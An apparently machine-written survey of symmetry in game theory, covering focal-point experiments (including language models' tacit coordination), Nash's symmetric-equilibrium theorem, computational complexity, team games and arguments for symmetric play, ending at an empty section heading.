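All of these theories take the available frames as given. Daskalova and Vriend instead model players who learn from experience which frame to use. A frame with few categories is quicker to learn, but when a category contains few actions, partners who choose from it are more likely to pick the same one. The finest frame is thus not always best for a learner. Their model fits data from an earlier coordination experiment, while a version without frames does not.

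### Experiments with equal payoffs

According to Janssen, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden were the first to run controlled experiments on focal points, in work published between 1992 and 1994. They asked people to match a partner on questions such as "name a car manufacturer", "name a mountain" and "name a year". Their measure of success, the coordination index, is the probability that two people drawn at random from the sample gave the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them give answer j, it is

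CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The three questions scored 0.80, 0.79 and 0.51. People who answered without trying to match anyone agreed much less often. So the players were not simply giving the first answer that came to mind, which Mehta and colleagues call primary salience. They may have been guessing what would come first to their partner's mind (secondary salience), or looking for a rule that would lead both to the same answer (Schelling salience).

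In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving people in Amsterdam and Nottingham lists of options under three instructions. "Pick" participants chose whatever they liked, "guess" participants guessed what a partner would choose, and "coordinate" participants tried to match their partner's choice. Secondary salience predicts that coordinators will choose much as guessers do. The main alternative is team reasoning, in which each player looks for the rule that would be best for both if both followed it, and this often leads them to choose the odd one out.

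The results differed between the Dutch and English participants. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, report two of the lists. When the list was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, 17% of the Dutch guessers named Mannheim, the only city that is not a capital, compared with 44% of those trying to coordinate. When the list was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51% of the English guessers named Paris, as did 61% of those trying to coordinate. The Dutch seem to have looked for the odd one out, and the English for the most prominent city. A later experiment by Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested team reasoning against the idea that players respond to a partner who picks at random. The results did not fit the random-partner idea.

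Gneezy and Rottenstreich are less impressed by people's ability to find focal points. They gave American students three options each and offered $5 for a match. The students first shuffled the cards showing the options, so nobody could rely on their order. A separate group had to identify the option that differed from the others.

| Options | Chose the Chinese city when trying to coordinate | Chose it when asked for the different one |
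|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% |

Most students used the category difference when the cards showed two obscure presidents, but with two famous ones they mostly didn't, and they matched about as often as chance would predict. The same difference was present in all three games, and students could easily find it when told to look. So players may not act on a distinction even when both could see it and it could in principle break the symmetry, which means an analyst can't conclude that players will reach an equilibrium just because it is attainable.

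### Small payoff differences

In the experiments so far, the players didn't care which option they matched on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) included games in which they did. In one game, each player imagined choosing between the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street, with a University of Chicago student as the partner. In the symmetric version, matching on either building gave both players $100. In the asymmetric version, matching on the Sears Tower gave Player 1 $100 and Player 2 $110, and matching on the AT&T Building reversed the amounts. According to the instructions in the web appendix, a second game used the letters X and Y and real money. Matching paid both players $5 in one version, and paid one player $5 and the other $6 in the other version.

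Players often coordinated on the label that stood out when payoffs were equal, but when payoffs were slightly unequal, the labels lost much of their effect and players frequently failed to match.

The asymmetric games have the structure of the Battle of the Sexes, and the labels distinguish the two outcomes as well as before. In the mixed equilibrium of the X and Y game, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 6/11, so they match just under half the time and earn about $2.73 each. If they coordinated on either label, even the less favoured player would get $5. That player would gain more than $2 over the mixed equilibrium and earn only $1 less than the other player.

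Each player now has a second way to describe the options, as "better for me" and "better for the other". Both players can use that description, but it leads them to different buildings. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest as an explanation that players start from a simple guess about the other and reason only a few steps ahead. Isoni and colleagues (2019) treat games with this structure as models of tacit bargaining, where people have to settle a conflict of interest without communicating. Labels are good evidence that players can break a symmetry between equally good outcomes, but weaker evidence in games like the allocation game, where breaking the symmetry means that one player gets less.

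### Language models

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, 14 for each city. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders. The main comparison pools seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. It uses a normalised index, the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

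The pooled models held their own against people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones when trying to coordinate. Part of the reason is that the pool mixes models with different habits. When Aharon and colleagues pooled only Llama models or only Qwen models, most of the Nottingham gap disappeared:

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
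|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In the "pick" rows, the models agree with one another even when they have no reason to, which partly explains their high scores. Going from "pick" to "coordinate" raises the human score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but raises the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. People change their answers when they need to match a partner, while the models mostly give the answers they would have given anyway, which works well if the partner is a similar model.

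More reasoning did not clearly help. Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the higher settings sometimes lowered its score. Its logs often contain long deliberations that end with choosing the first option on the list. Because the order was random, the players could not use position to coordinate, as they could have if they had seen the same list.

Telling the models more about the frame worked better. In one question, players try to match by choosing among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Most people choose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt placed the model and its partner in Nottingham and asked for a choice that suited someone from there, the models chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74. The same kind of prompt failed on a choice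 among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, where people favour Florida. A prompt to choose the most different option moved the models to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and they scored 2.86, almost the same as the human 2.88. But models that match each other on Ontario will still fail to match people who choose Florida.

### Choosing the frame afterwards

An analyst who is free to choose how to describe a game can fit the description to the players' choices after the fact. If two players both choose B in the three-action game, the analyst can say that B had a distinct label for them, and could have said the same about C if they had both chosen C. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden themselves warned that an explanation by salience may be "nothing more than an ex post rationalization". Janssen argues that variable frame theory can accommodate almost any choice if nobody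 measures availability separately from the choices.

The objection applies to explanations that choose the frame to fit the outcome, but it is much weaker when the analyst fixes the frame before seeing the outcome. If both players can distinguish only A, the theory implies that they cannot reliably match on B, and an experiment could show that they do.

Researchers have found several ways to measure frames beforehand. In a 1997 experiment, Bacharach and Michele Bernasconi estimated the availability of different features from the same subjects' behaviour in earlier tasks and from their written reports. These estimates predicted choices in coordination games quite well. The experiment tested the theory and the measurements together, so a failure would not have shown which was wrong. Gneezy and Rottenstreich used separate tasks to measure which options people liked, which they expected others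 to pick, and which they could identify as different. They could then test the idea that people use any distinction they can see, and the results for the famous presidents went against it.

An analyst who has no such measurements can solve the game under more than one plausible frame. If two strangers in the allocation game see no numbers, names or other cues, they can reach only the mixed equilibrium. If they might both have seen a number on the screen, the analyst must also keep the two pure equilibria as candidates. The players cannot break a symmetry that holds under every plausible frame, so the analyst can safely impose it when computing equilibria.

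## How to find an equilibrium that respects the symmetries

After working out which symmetries the players cannot break, an analyst needs to know whether any equilibrium respects them. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all of its symmetries at once. Such an equilibrium also respects any subset of those symmetries, so a finite game has at least one candidate whichever symmetries the frame leaves unbroken.

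### Nash's theorem

The proof starts from a rule for adjusting strategies. Take any strategy profile and hold everyone but player i fixed. For each of i's actions, compute how much more it would pay than i's current strategy. Call this the action's gain, gᵢ(a), and count it as 0 if the action would pay less. The rule adds each gain to the action's probability and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. If Gᵢ is the sum of player i's gains,

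new sᵢ(a) = [sᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)] / [1 + Gᵢ]

A profile that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. The worst action that a player uses with positive probability has a payoff no higher than the player's average, so its gain is 0. If any other action had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the worst action's probability would fall. Since the rule leaves that probability unchanged, no action has a positive gain, and the player cannot do better by deviating.

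The gains depend only on the payoffs, which a symmetry preserves, so applying the symmetry and then adjusting gives the same result as adjusting and then applying the symmetry. If a symmetry leaves a profile unchanged, it therefore also leaves the adjusted profile unchanged. This means that adjusting a symmetry-respecting profile always produces another symmetry-respecting profile.

The set of profiles that respect the symmetries contains the profile in which every player chooses uniformly at random, so it is not empty. It is also closed, bounded and convex (any weighted average of two profiles in the set is also in the set). By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a set into itself leaves some point unchanged. Nash's map is continuous, takes this set into itself, and leaves only equilibria unchanged, so some equilibrium respects the symmetries.

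In the allocation game, the set is the range of possible values of q, the players' common probability of choosing High. If both players start at q = 1/2, High's expected payoff is 1 and the average is 3/4, so High's gain is 1/4. Low's gain is 0, so both players move to (1/2 + 1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 0.6. The rule leaves only q = 2/3 unchanged, which is the mixed equilibrium. The two pure equilibria are also fixed points of the rule, but they lie outside the set. The proof doesn't give a general method for computing equilibria, because in some games repeating the adjustment never converges.

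### Limits of the theorem

The symmetric equilibrium that Nash's theorem guarantees may have to be mixed. This is true in the allocation game, which also has two asymmetric pure equilibria, and in Rock-Paper-Scissors, which has no pure equilibrium at all. According to *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium unless it is a generalised Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which every action loses to some other action. If some action never loses, both players can choose it, and neither can win by switching. If every action loses to another, there is no pure equilibrium, because at least one player is not winning and could win by switching to an action that beats the opponent's.

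The theorem also requires the game to be finite. Some symmetric games with infinitely many actions have no equilibrium. Others have only asymmetric equilibria, and Fey (2012) gives two examples in *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria*.

An extension of the allocation game shows how this can happen. In it, each player can choose High or Low or name any positive whole number. The table gives a player's own payoff.

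| | Opponent chooses High | Opponent chooses Low | Opponent names a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name a number | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 if larger, 1/2 if equal, 0 if smaller |

High for one player and Low for the other is still an equilibrium. The player in the lesser role gets 1 and would get only 0.9 by naming a number. But there is no symmetric equilibrium, even in mixed strategies:

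- If the players never name numbers, they must be playing the old mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2/3 to each. Either could get 0.9 by naming a number.
- If they sometimes name numbers, there is some number n that both name with positive probability. Naming n + 1 instead is always at least as good, and it turns a tie at n into a win. So n is not a best response.

If the players could name no number above 100, the game would be finite, and both naming 100 would be a symmetric equilibrium. Without the cap, a player can always name a larger number, so this is no longer an equilibrium.

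The problem in this game comes from its unbounded action set. *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria: examples with continuous payoff functions* (2023) constructs other two-player games of this type, where the payoffs are continuous but the action sets are not compact (roughly, they have no last point in some direction). In Fey's game, the action set is compact but the payoffs are discontinuous.

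If a totally symmetric two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, it also has a symmetric one. Suppose x for Player 1 and y for Player 2 is an equilibrium. By symmetry, so is y for Player 1 and x for Player 2. Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so both players choosing x is an equilibrium too. *Symmetric zero-sum games with only asymmetric equilibria* (Xefteris, 2015) shows that this guarantee does not extend to three players. One of its examples is the Hotelling–Downs model, a standard model of elections, with three candidates who each choose a political position.

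A game whose payoffs jump can still have a symmetric equilibrium. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) studies symmetric games in which n players compete for a fixed total of 1 and the payoffs jump at ties. Each player gets 1/n in any symmetric profile, and a 1999 theorem by Philip Reny then implies that a symmetric mixed equilibrium exists when the set of positions is finite or compact.

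One can also enlarge the set of strategies. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, proved that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if mixed strategies need only be finitely additive. In the number game, a player using such a strategy could be certain to name a number yet have probability 0 of naming any particular one, which ordinary probability theory does not allow. The theorem does not guarantee a symmetric equilibrium, so an analyst of an infinite game has to check that one exists before requiring it.

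### One probability per orbit

In a finite game, an equilibrium that respects the symmetries gives all the actions in an orbit the same probability, so the analyst needs only one unknown per orbit. The analyst also needs to test only one action from each orbit, because if one is a profitable deviation, so are all the others in that orbit.

The colour game has eight actions, four for each player, but only two orbits if the players can't tell yellow, blue and green apart. Let r be the probability of naming red. Each of the other colours then has probability (1 − r)/3. The players match on red with probability r², and on each other colour with probability (1 − r)²/9, so the expected payoff is

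10r² + 3 × 12 × (1 − r)²/9 = 10r² + 4(1 − r)²

We can find the equilibria by comparing a single player's payoffs from each colour. Red gives 10r, and any other colour gives 12(1 − r)/3 = 4(1 − r). The players can use only red, only the other colours, or a mix of the two. In the last case the two payoffs must be equal, so r = 2/7.

| Probability of red | Red pays | Each other colour pays | Expected payoff |
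|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 | 20/7, about 2.86 |

The third equilibrium, r = 2/7, is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the partner names red with probability 2/7, every colour gives an expected payoff of 20/7. Yet r = 2/7 gives the lowest expected payoff of any value of r. If both players change the probability of red by the same amount d, in either direction, the expected payoff rises to 20/7 + 14d².

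Without the symmetry requirement, the colour game has fifteen equilibria, one for each non-empty set of colours that the players might mix over. Requiring the players to treat yellow, blue and green alike leaves three of them, and choosing among those three takes a further argument.

The answer also depends on which symmetries the analyst imposes. *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021) describes four radio stations at the corners of a square, each of which broadcasts either weather or music. People at each corner can hear their own station and the two next to it. Each corner adds 2 to the stations' common payoff if people there can hear both weather and music, 1 if they can hear only weather, and 0 if only music.

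If the stations must respect every rotation of the square, they all use the same strategy, and they do best when each broadcasts music with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.41. This gives a total of about 6.63 out of a possible 8. If they must respect only the half-turn, opposite stations still have to match but neighbours can differ. One opposite pair can then broadcast weather and the other music, which gives the full 8. Both solutions are Nash equilibria, but the stations can reach the second only if they share some way to tell the two pairs apart.

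At the other extreme, there may be only one orbit. Tewolde and colleagues describe a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with any number of players and m actions arranged in a circle. Each action beats the next one around the circle, and a player's payoff is the number of opponents they beat minus the number who beat them. Rotating the players leaves the game unchanged, and so does rotating everyone's actions by one place, so all the actions are in a single orbit. The only profile that respects these symmetries has everyone choosing uniformly at random. Nash's theorem guarantees that some symmetry-respecting profile is an equilibrium, so it must be this one, and no calculation is needed. The same is true of Rock-Paper-Scissors-Lizard-Spock, the five-action version.

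### How hard the computation is

Most games have more than a couple of orbits, which can make the equations hard to solve. The solution may also be irrational even when every payoff is a whole number, as with the radio stations. Algorithms therefore usually search for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Their running time depends on the size of the payoff table and the number of digits of accuracy.

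This problem always has a solution, and solutions are easy to check, so the usual way to show that a problem is hard, proving it NP-complete, does not fit. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, explain that such a search problem can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which would be a great surprise. Computer scientists instead classify these problems by the kind of argument that guarantees a solution. For problems in the class PPAD, it is a fixed-point argument like Nash's. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and under standard cryptographic assumptions there isn't one.

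Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem stays PPAD-complete when the equilibrium has to respect a given set of symmetries. So this requirement makes the search no harder in the worst case, and the fixed-point and path-following methods that work for ordinary equilibria still apply.

In a particular game, though, requiring the equilibrium to be symmetric can turn an easy search into a hard one. Tewolde and colleagues take a two-player symmetric game with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which a symmetric equilibrium is hard to find, and add one action. If exactly one player chooses the new action, both get 2. If both choose it, both get −10. An asymmetric equilibrium is now easy to find, because one player can take the new action and the other can take anything else. In a symmetric equilibrium, however, each player must use the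 new action with a probability between 1/13 and 1/7, and otherwise play a symmetric equilibrium of the original game.

Deciding whether a symmetric two-player game has an asymmetric equilibrium is NP-complete, a result that Tewolde and colleagues credit to *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria* (2014). The problem can be NP-complete because such an equilibrium need not exist.

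Requiring symmetry makes the biggest difference in team games, also called common-payoff games, where all players get the same payoff in every outcome. Without this requirement, finding an equilibrium is trivial, because the outcome with the highest payoff is an equilibrium. That outcome often breaks the symmetries, as matching on yellow does in the colour game. Finding an equilibrium that respects them is CLS-complete. CLS is a class inside PPAD that captures the difficulty of finding a point where gradient descent stops. Tewolde and colleagues proved this completeness result for games with five players, and Ghosh and Hollender showed that it also holds for two.

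Symmetric equilibria are closely linked to gradient descent. If both players in a symmetric two-player team game use the same strategy and both shift a little probability towards some action, the payoff changes, to a first approximation, by twice as much as if one player did so alone. The symmetric equilibria are therefore exactly the stationary points of the payoff, where no small joint shift gives a first-order improvement. Stationary points can be minima as well as maxima, so the minimum at r = 2/7 is also an equilibrium.

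The hardness of two-player team games matters only at very high accuracy. Ghosh and Hollender note that gradient descent finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. It is therefore feasible to compute an equilibrium with an error of one in a thousand, but it may not be feasible to compute one to a hundred correct digits.

The problem becomes easy when the number of orbits is small and fixed. For two players, the algorithm by Tewolde and colleagues tries every set of orbits that the players might use and solves linear equations for each. The colour game has three such sets, and each gives one of its three equilibria. With more players the equations are polynomial, but a computer can still solve them efficiently to any desired accuracy when there are few unknowns.

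The other easy case is a two-player zero-sum game, where the analyst doesn't have to find the symmetries. The analyst can choose the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Only one equilibrium can have the smallest sum, because the equilibria form a convex set, so the average of two that tied would also be an equilibrium and would have a smaller sum. A symmetry maps equilibria to equilibria without changing the sum, so it must map this one to itself.

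In the circular version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with two players and four actions, for example, a player in equilibrium can mix evenly between the first and third actions, mix evenly between the second and fourth, or use any average of the two. The rule picks the even mixture of all four, as the symmetries require. This shortcut avoids searching for the symmetries, which can be hard even in zero-sum games.

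### Local optima in team games

In large team games, people mostly use methods that improve a strategy a little at a time. These may stop at a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves. A local optimum need not be an equilibrium, because one player might gain by making a large change. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is always an equilibrium when the search covers all the symmetric mixed strategies of a team game. If no small symmetric change raises the common payoff, no player can raise it by deviating alone, however large the deviation.

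The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain g by switching to some action, and let all n interchangeable players shift a small probability ε towards that action. The chance that this changes exactly one player's choice is about nε, and each such change is worth g on average. The chance that it changes two or more choices is proportional to ε². If ε is small enough, the gain of about nεg outweighs any harm from these rarer cases. A small symmetric change therefore raises the payoff, so the starting point was not a local optimum.

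Emmons and colleagues state the theorem for symmetries that swap players and conjecture that it also holds for those that rename actions. Tewolde and colleagues' result on stationary points also covers that case. In the colour game, r = 1 and r = 0 are both local optima and equilibria. The converse fails, since r = 2/7 is an equilibrium but not a local optimum.

The theorem covers deviations by one player at a time, and Emmons and colleagues warn that two players who deviate in different directions may still improve on a symmetric optimum. In their example, two self-driving taxis can each serve one of two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best symmetric strategy is for each taxi to choose either group with equal probability, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. If only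 one taxi changes its probabilities, the expected payoff stays at 1.5. But if one taxi raises its probability of serving the home group by d and the other raises its probability of serving the work group by d, the expected payoff rises to 1.5 + 2d².

This is typical of mixed optima. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a local symmetric optimum is also a local optimum among asymmetric profiles exactly when it is pure. In one of their examples with a pure optimum, ten robots get 1 if they all choose a, slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the others choose c, and 0 otherwise. If the robots tried for the higher payoff by each choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they would succeed only 39% of the time. Choosing a is the best symmetric strategy, and no small joint deviation improves on it.

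To see how common mixed optima are, Emmons and colleagues generated team games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination. They made twenty attempts to find the best symmetric strategy in each game, half with a standard optimisation method and half with a model of how populations evolve. When the payoffs were random, the best strategy they found was mixed in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. In games that reward everyone for choosing the same action, the best strategy they found was always pure. A single attempt could stop at an inferior optimum, and in the least favourable settings it found the best known strategy 24% of the time. The best of ten attempts found it at least 87% of the time.

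The warning matters more if the players can make the joint deviation. In the colour game, mixing evenly over yellow, blue and green is a local optimum worth 4. If both players raised the probability of yellow by d and lowered the other two equally, they would get 4 + 18d², but they can do this only if they share a way to pick out yellow.

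## Arguments for requiring symmetric play

In the allocation game, the symmetric equilibrium is worth 2/3 to each player, while even the worse role in a pure equilibrium is worth 1. An analyst who insists on the symmetric equilibrium therefore needs a good reason. Of the six main arguments for requiring symmetric play, some support symmetric equilibria, while others support only symmetric beliefs, or symmetric strategies that may not form an equilibrium.

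### Advice to players without names

Kuzmics and colleagues ask what an adviser could usefully announce to all the players at once. Their argument has three premises:

- Players will follow public advice only if nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it, so the advice must describe a Nash equilibrium.
- The players have no commonly known names or characteristics that the adviser could use to address them separately.
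- The players cannot communicate with each other after hearing the advice.

Suppose the adviser announces that one player should choose High and the other Low. Both players hear the same advice, and neither knows which role is theirs, so they may both choose High. They can be sure of following the advice only if it gives everyone the same strategy, such as "choose High with probability 2/3". The adviser can therefore recommend only symmetric equilibria.

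The harm from ambiguous advice varies between games. If each player in the allocation game picks one of the two roles at random, they get 3/4 each on average, slightly more than in the symmetric equilibrium. Ambiguous advice does more harm in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In a version from Tewolde and colleagues, both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and has an expected payoff of −0.1. If the drivers pick roles at random, the expected payoff falls to −2.5 each. If each aims for their own favourite equilibrium, both go straight and get −10.

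The argument depends most on the premise that the players have no names. Kuzmics and colleagues accept that if everyone knows that one player is a man and the other a woman, the adviser can give them different advice. An earlier draft, *Symmetric players in repeated games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2010), contrasts this with an anonymous auction, where an adviser might want two bidders to bid differently but cannot tell them who should make which bid.

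One objection is that people are rarely so alike and can create differences where none exist. In *The evolution of taking roles*, Herold and Kuzmics (2020) model people who each adopt one of several visible labels and then choose an action based on the opponent's label. They find that a hierarchy among the labels can emerge only in games where a player who takes the weaker role wants the opponent to take the stronger one. The allocation game is one of these, because a player who chooses Low gets 1 if the opponent chooses High and 0 otherwise.

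Visible labels defeat the argument by making its second premise false. When two people with different labels meet, they can use the labels to break the symmetry, and the adviser can use the labels too. The argument still applies when two people with the same label meet.

Some experimental evidence supports the argument's prediction. Kuzmics and Rodenburger (2018), in *A case of evolutionary stable attainable equilibrium in the lab*, had 28 people play a voting game 24 times, each time dividing them at random into two groups of 14. The reshuffling gave players little chance to settle into fixed roles. After allowing for risk aversion, they could not reject the hypothesis that play followed a particular attainable equilibrium in every round. This evidence is fairly weak, since the data might also be compatible with other hypotheses.

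### One solution for each game

A second argument starts from Nash's premise that rational play has a unique solution in each game. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory adds an invariance requirement that two games have corresponding solutions if they differ only in the names of players and actions, or in the units of each player's payoffs.

Together, these premises imply symmetry. Write F(G) for the solution of a game G, and φ for a relabelling. Invariance requires

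F(φ(G)) = φ(F(G))

If φ is a symmetry of G, then φ(G) = G, so F(G) = φ(F(G)). The solution must stay the same under every symmetry of the game. A theory that gave High to Player 1 in the allocation game would fail this requirement, because exchanging the players leaves the game unchanged but gives High to Player 2.

The proof works only if F(G) is a single equilibrium. A theory might instead return both pure equilibria of the allocation game without choosing between them. Exchanging the players turns each equilibrium into the other, so the pair stays the same and the theory satisfies invariance. One can therefore agree that labels should not matter and still reject the symmetry requirement.

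Defenders of uniqueness can reply that players can't determine what to do from a theory with two answers. A single answer would be useful, but that isn't evidence that rationality supplies one. Van Damme describes a more permissive kind of theory, which recommends a set of actions to each player. Every recommended action must be a best response to some belief about the others' recommended actions. In the allocation game, such a theory can recommend both High and Low to both players. This treats the players alike and is consistent, but it doesn't select an equilibrium.

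### Games with only one equilibrium

In some games, nobody has to assume uniqueness, because there is only one equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, study such games. They want to justify equilibrium play without assuming that the players know each other to be rational. Their solution concepts name a set of plausible actions for each player, both in the full game and in every smaller game that results from removing actions. They impose two conditions:

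- **Rationality:** there is a single belief about the opponent to which all of a player's plausible actions are best responses.
- **Inheritance:** plausible actions stay plausible after the players discard implausible ones.

Brandl and Brandt assume symmetry in their treatment of symmetric games. The solution concept must give both players the same plausible actions, and the two conditions apply only to smaller games in which both players have the same actions available. They also assume that each of these games has a unique Nash equilibrium. They prove that the plausible actions are exactly those played with positive probability in that equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, all three actions are plausible. The theorem doesn't determine how often the players should choose each one.

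These games have only one equilibrium, and Nash's theorem guarantees that they have a symmetric one, so the equilibrium would be symmetric even without an assumption about solution concepts.

The theorem doesn't cover the allocation game because the game has three equilibria, but we can still check which solutions the two conditions allow. Suppose first that the conditions apply to every smaller game, including those in which only one player has lost an action. Three solutions for the full game then satisfy the conditions, one for each Nash equilibrium. Requiring a symmetric solution concept would select the mixed equilibrium, since only that one gives both players the same plausible actions.

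If the conditions apply only to smaller games in which both players have the same actions, as in Brandl and Brandt's theorem, a solution concept that names only High for both players also meets them. High is a best response to the belief that the opponent will choose Low, and it is still plausible in the smaller game where it is the only action. Yet if both players choose High, they get nothing, and either could do better by switching. So when a game has several equilibria, a symmetric solution concept that meets these conditions may not select an equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt say that the equilibrium players settle on in such games is "a matter of convention".

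### No reason to expect one equilibrium over another

A more modest argument uses the principle of insufficient reason and concerns what the players should believe. The two pure equilibria of the allocation game are mirror images, so any reason based only on the payoffs for expecting one is an equally good reason for expecting the other. A player should therefore not expect one more than the other.

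If players apply this directly, they collide. A player who thinks the two pure equilibria are equally likely expects the opponent to choose High half the time, which makes High the better choice. The opponent reasons the same way, so both choose High and get 0.

To reach the mixed equilibrium, we must also assume that each player expects the other to reason the same way. Suppose both players believe that the other will choose High with some probability other than 2/3. One action is then strictly better for both, so each should expect the other to take that action for certain, which contradicts the belief. The only consistent belief is therefore that the other player will choose High with probability 2/3.

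But a player who holds this belief has no reason to randomise, and may as well choose High. If both players do so, they collide, even though each chose a best response to their belief. The colour game has the same problem, since a player who thinks a partner is equally likely to name yellow, blue or green can name yellow every time.

One reply is to interpret the mixed equilibrium as describing the players' beliefs. The argument then supports a conclusion about what each player should expect the others to do, but not about what that player should do.

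The analyst's uncertainty also differs from the players'. Suppose the two players have privately agreed who will take High, and the analyst knows about the agreement but not its content. The analyst should consider the two pure equilibria equally likely. This forecast treats the players alike but implies that they never collide, whereas in the mixed equilibrium they collide five times out of nine. So an analyst who has no idea which player will take the better role cannot conclude from this alone that the players are randomising independently.

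### Private differences between the players

Kuzmics and Rogers (2010), in *An Incomplete Information Justification of Symmetric Equilibrium in Symmetric Games*, try to justify symmetric play using the players' incomplete information about each other. A small model shows how this can work and why no individual needs to randomise.

Suppose people come in several types, such as early risers and night owls. A person's type has no effect on anyone's payoffs, and nobody else can see it. Chance pairs people from one large population, and each person's choice can depend only on their own type. Write pₜ for the share of type t in the population, and xₜ(a) for the probability that a person of that type takes action a. Everybody then faces an opponent who, on average, takes action a with probability

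x(a) = Σₜ pₜ × xₜ(a)

In equilibrium, the types can behave differently from one another, but they all use only best responses to this average strategy x. Since x is an average of what the types do, it also puts probability only on best responses to x. If both players used x in the original game, neither could gain by deviating, so they would be in a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

In the allocation game, suppose two-thirds of the population are early risers, who always choose High, and the rest are night owls, who always choose Low. A random opponent chooses High with probability 2/3, so nobody gains by switching. The population as a whole plays the mixed equilibrium, although nobody randomises. If the population were split evenly, the same behaviour would not be an equilibrium, because High would be the better choice and the night owls would want to switch. They could restore equilibrium by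 choosing High a third of the time, which would bring the probability that a random opponent chooses High back to 2/3.

The model avoids the objection that symmetric beliefs don't force a player to randomise, because its probabilities come from differences between people. Its weakness is that the matching process already treats the players symmetrically. If a host always seats an early riser opposite a night owl, and everyone knows this, early risers can choose High and night owls Low, so the players never collide. The same is true if people are paired at random but can see each other's types.

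An analyst can at least check whether two people come from the same population and whether they can see a relevant difference between them, whereas it is hard to see what could establish that reason must select one equilibrium in every game. For strangers who meet once, this model and the argument about public advice seem to be the best reasons to require a symmetric equilibrium.

### Fairness between positions

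The argument from fairness starts from the idea that any participant might have ended up in any player's position. Tewolde and colleagues trace this idea to work by David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker in 1952, and compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what place they will have in society. According to this argument, people who don't know whether they will be Player 1 or Player 2 should not accept a solution that favours either player.

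The allocation game provides an argument against requiring symmetric play. Suppose a fair coin decides who will be Player 1, and everyone expects Player 1 to choose High and Player 2 to choose Low. Before the toss, each participant has an expected payoff of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. A participant who cares about expected payoffs would prefer the asymmetric equilibrium, and the coin toss makes it fair in the sense that both have the same chance of getting the better role.

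Random assignment also makes this arrangement symmetric. A strategy for the larger game, which includes the coin toss, specifies what to do in each position. Both participants can use the same strategy, "choose High as Player 1 and Low as Player 2". So a symmetric equilibrium of the larger game can lead to asymmetric play in the original one.

A defender of the mixed equilibrium could reply that the participants may not learn their positions. That would prevent them from following the strategy, but it is a problem of information rather than fairness. The mixed equilibrium also produces unequal outcomes, except when both players get nothing.

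Fairness is a better reason to care about the symmetries of the game itself. If any participant might have to take either position, the two positions should be equally strong, as they are in Matching Pennies. This is a standard for designing games, and it doesn't help players choose an equilibrium.

### Copies of one decision-maker

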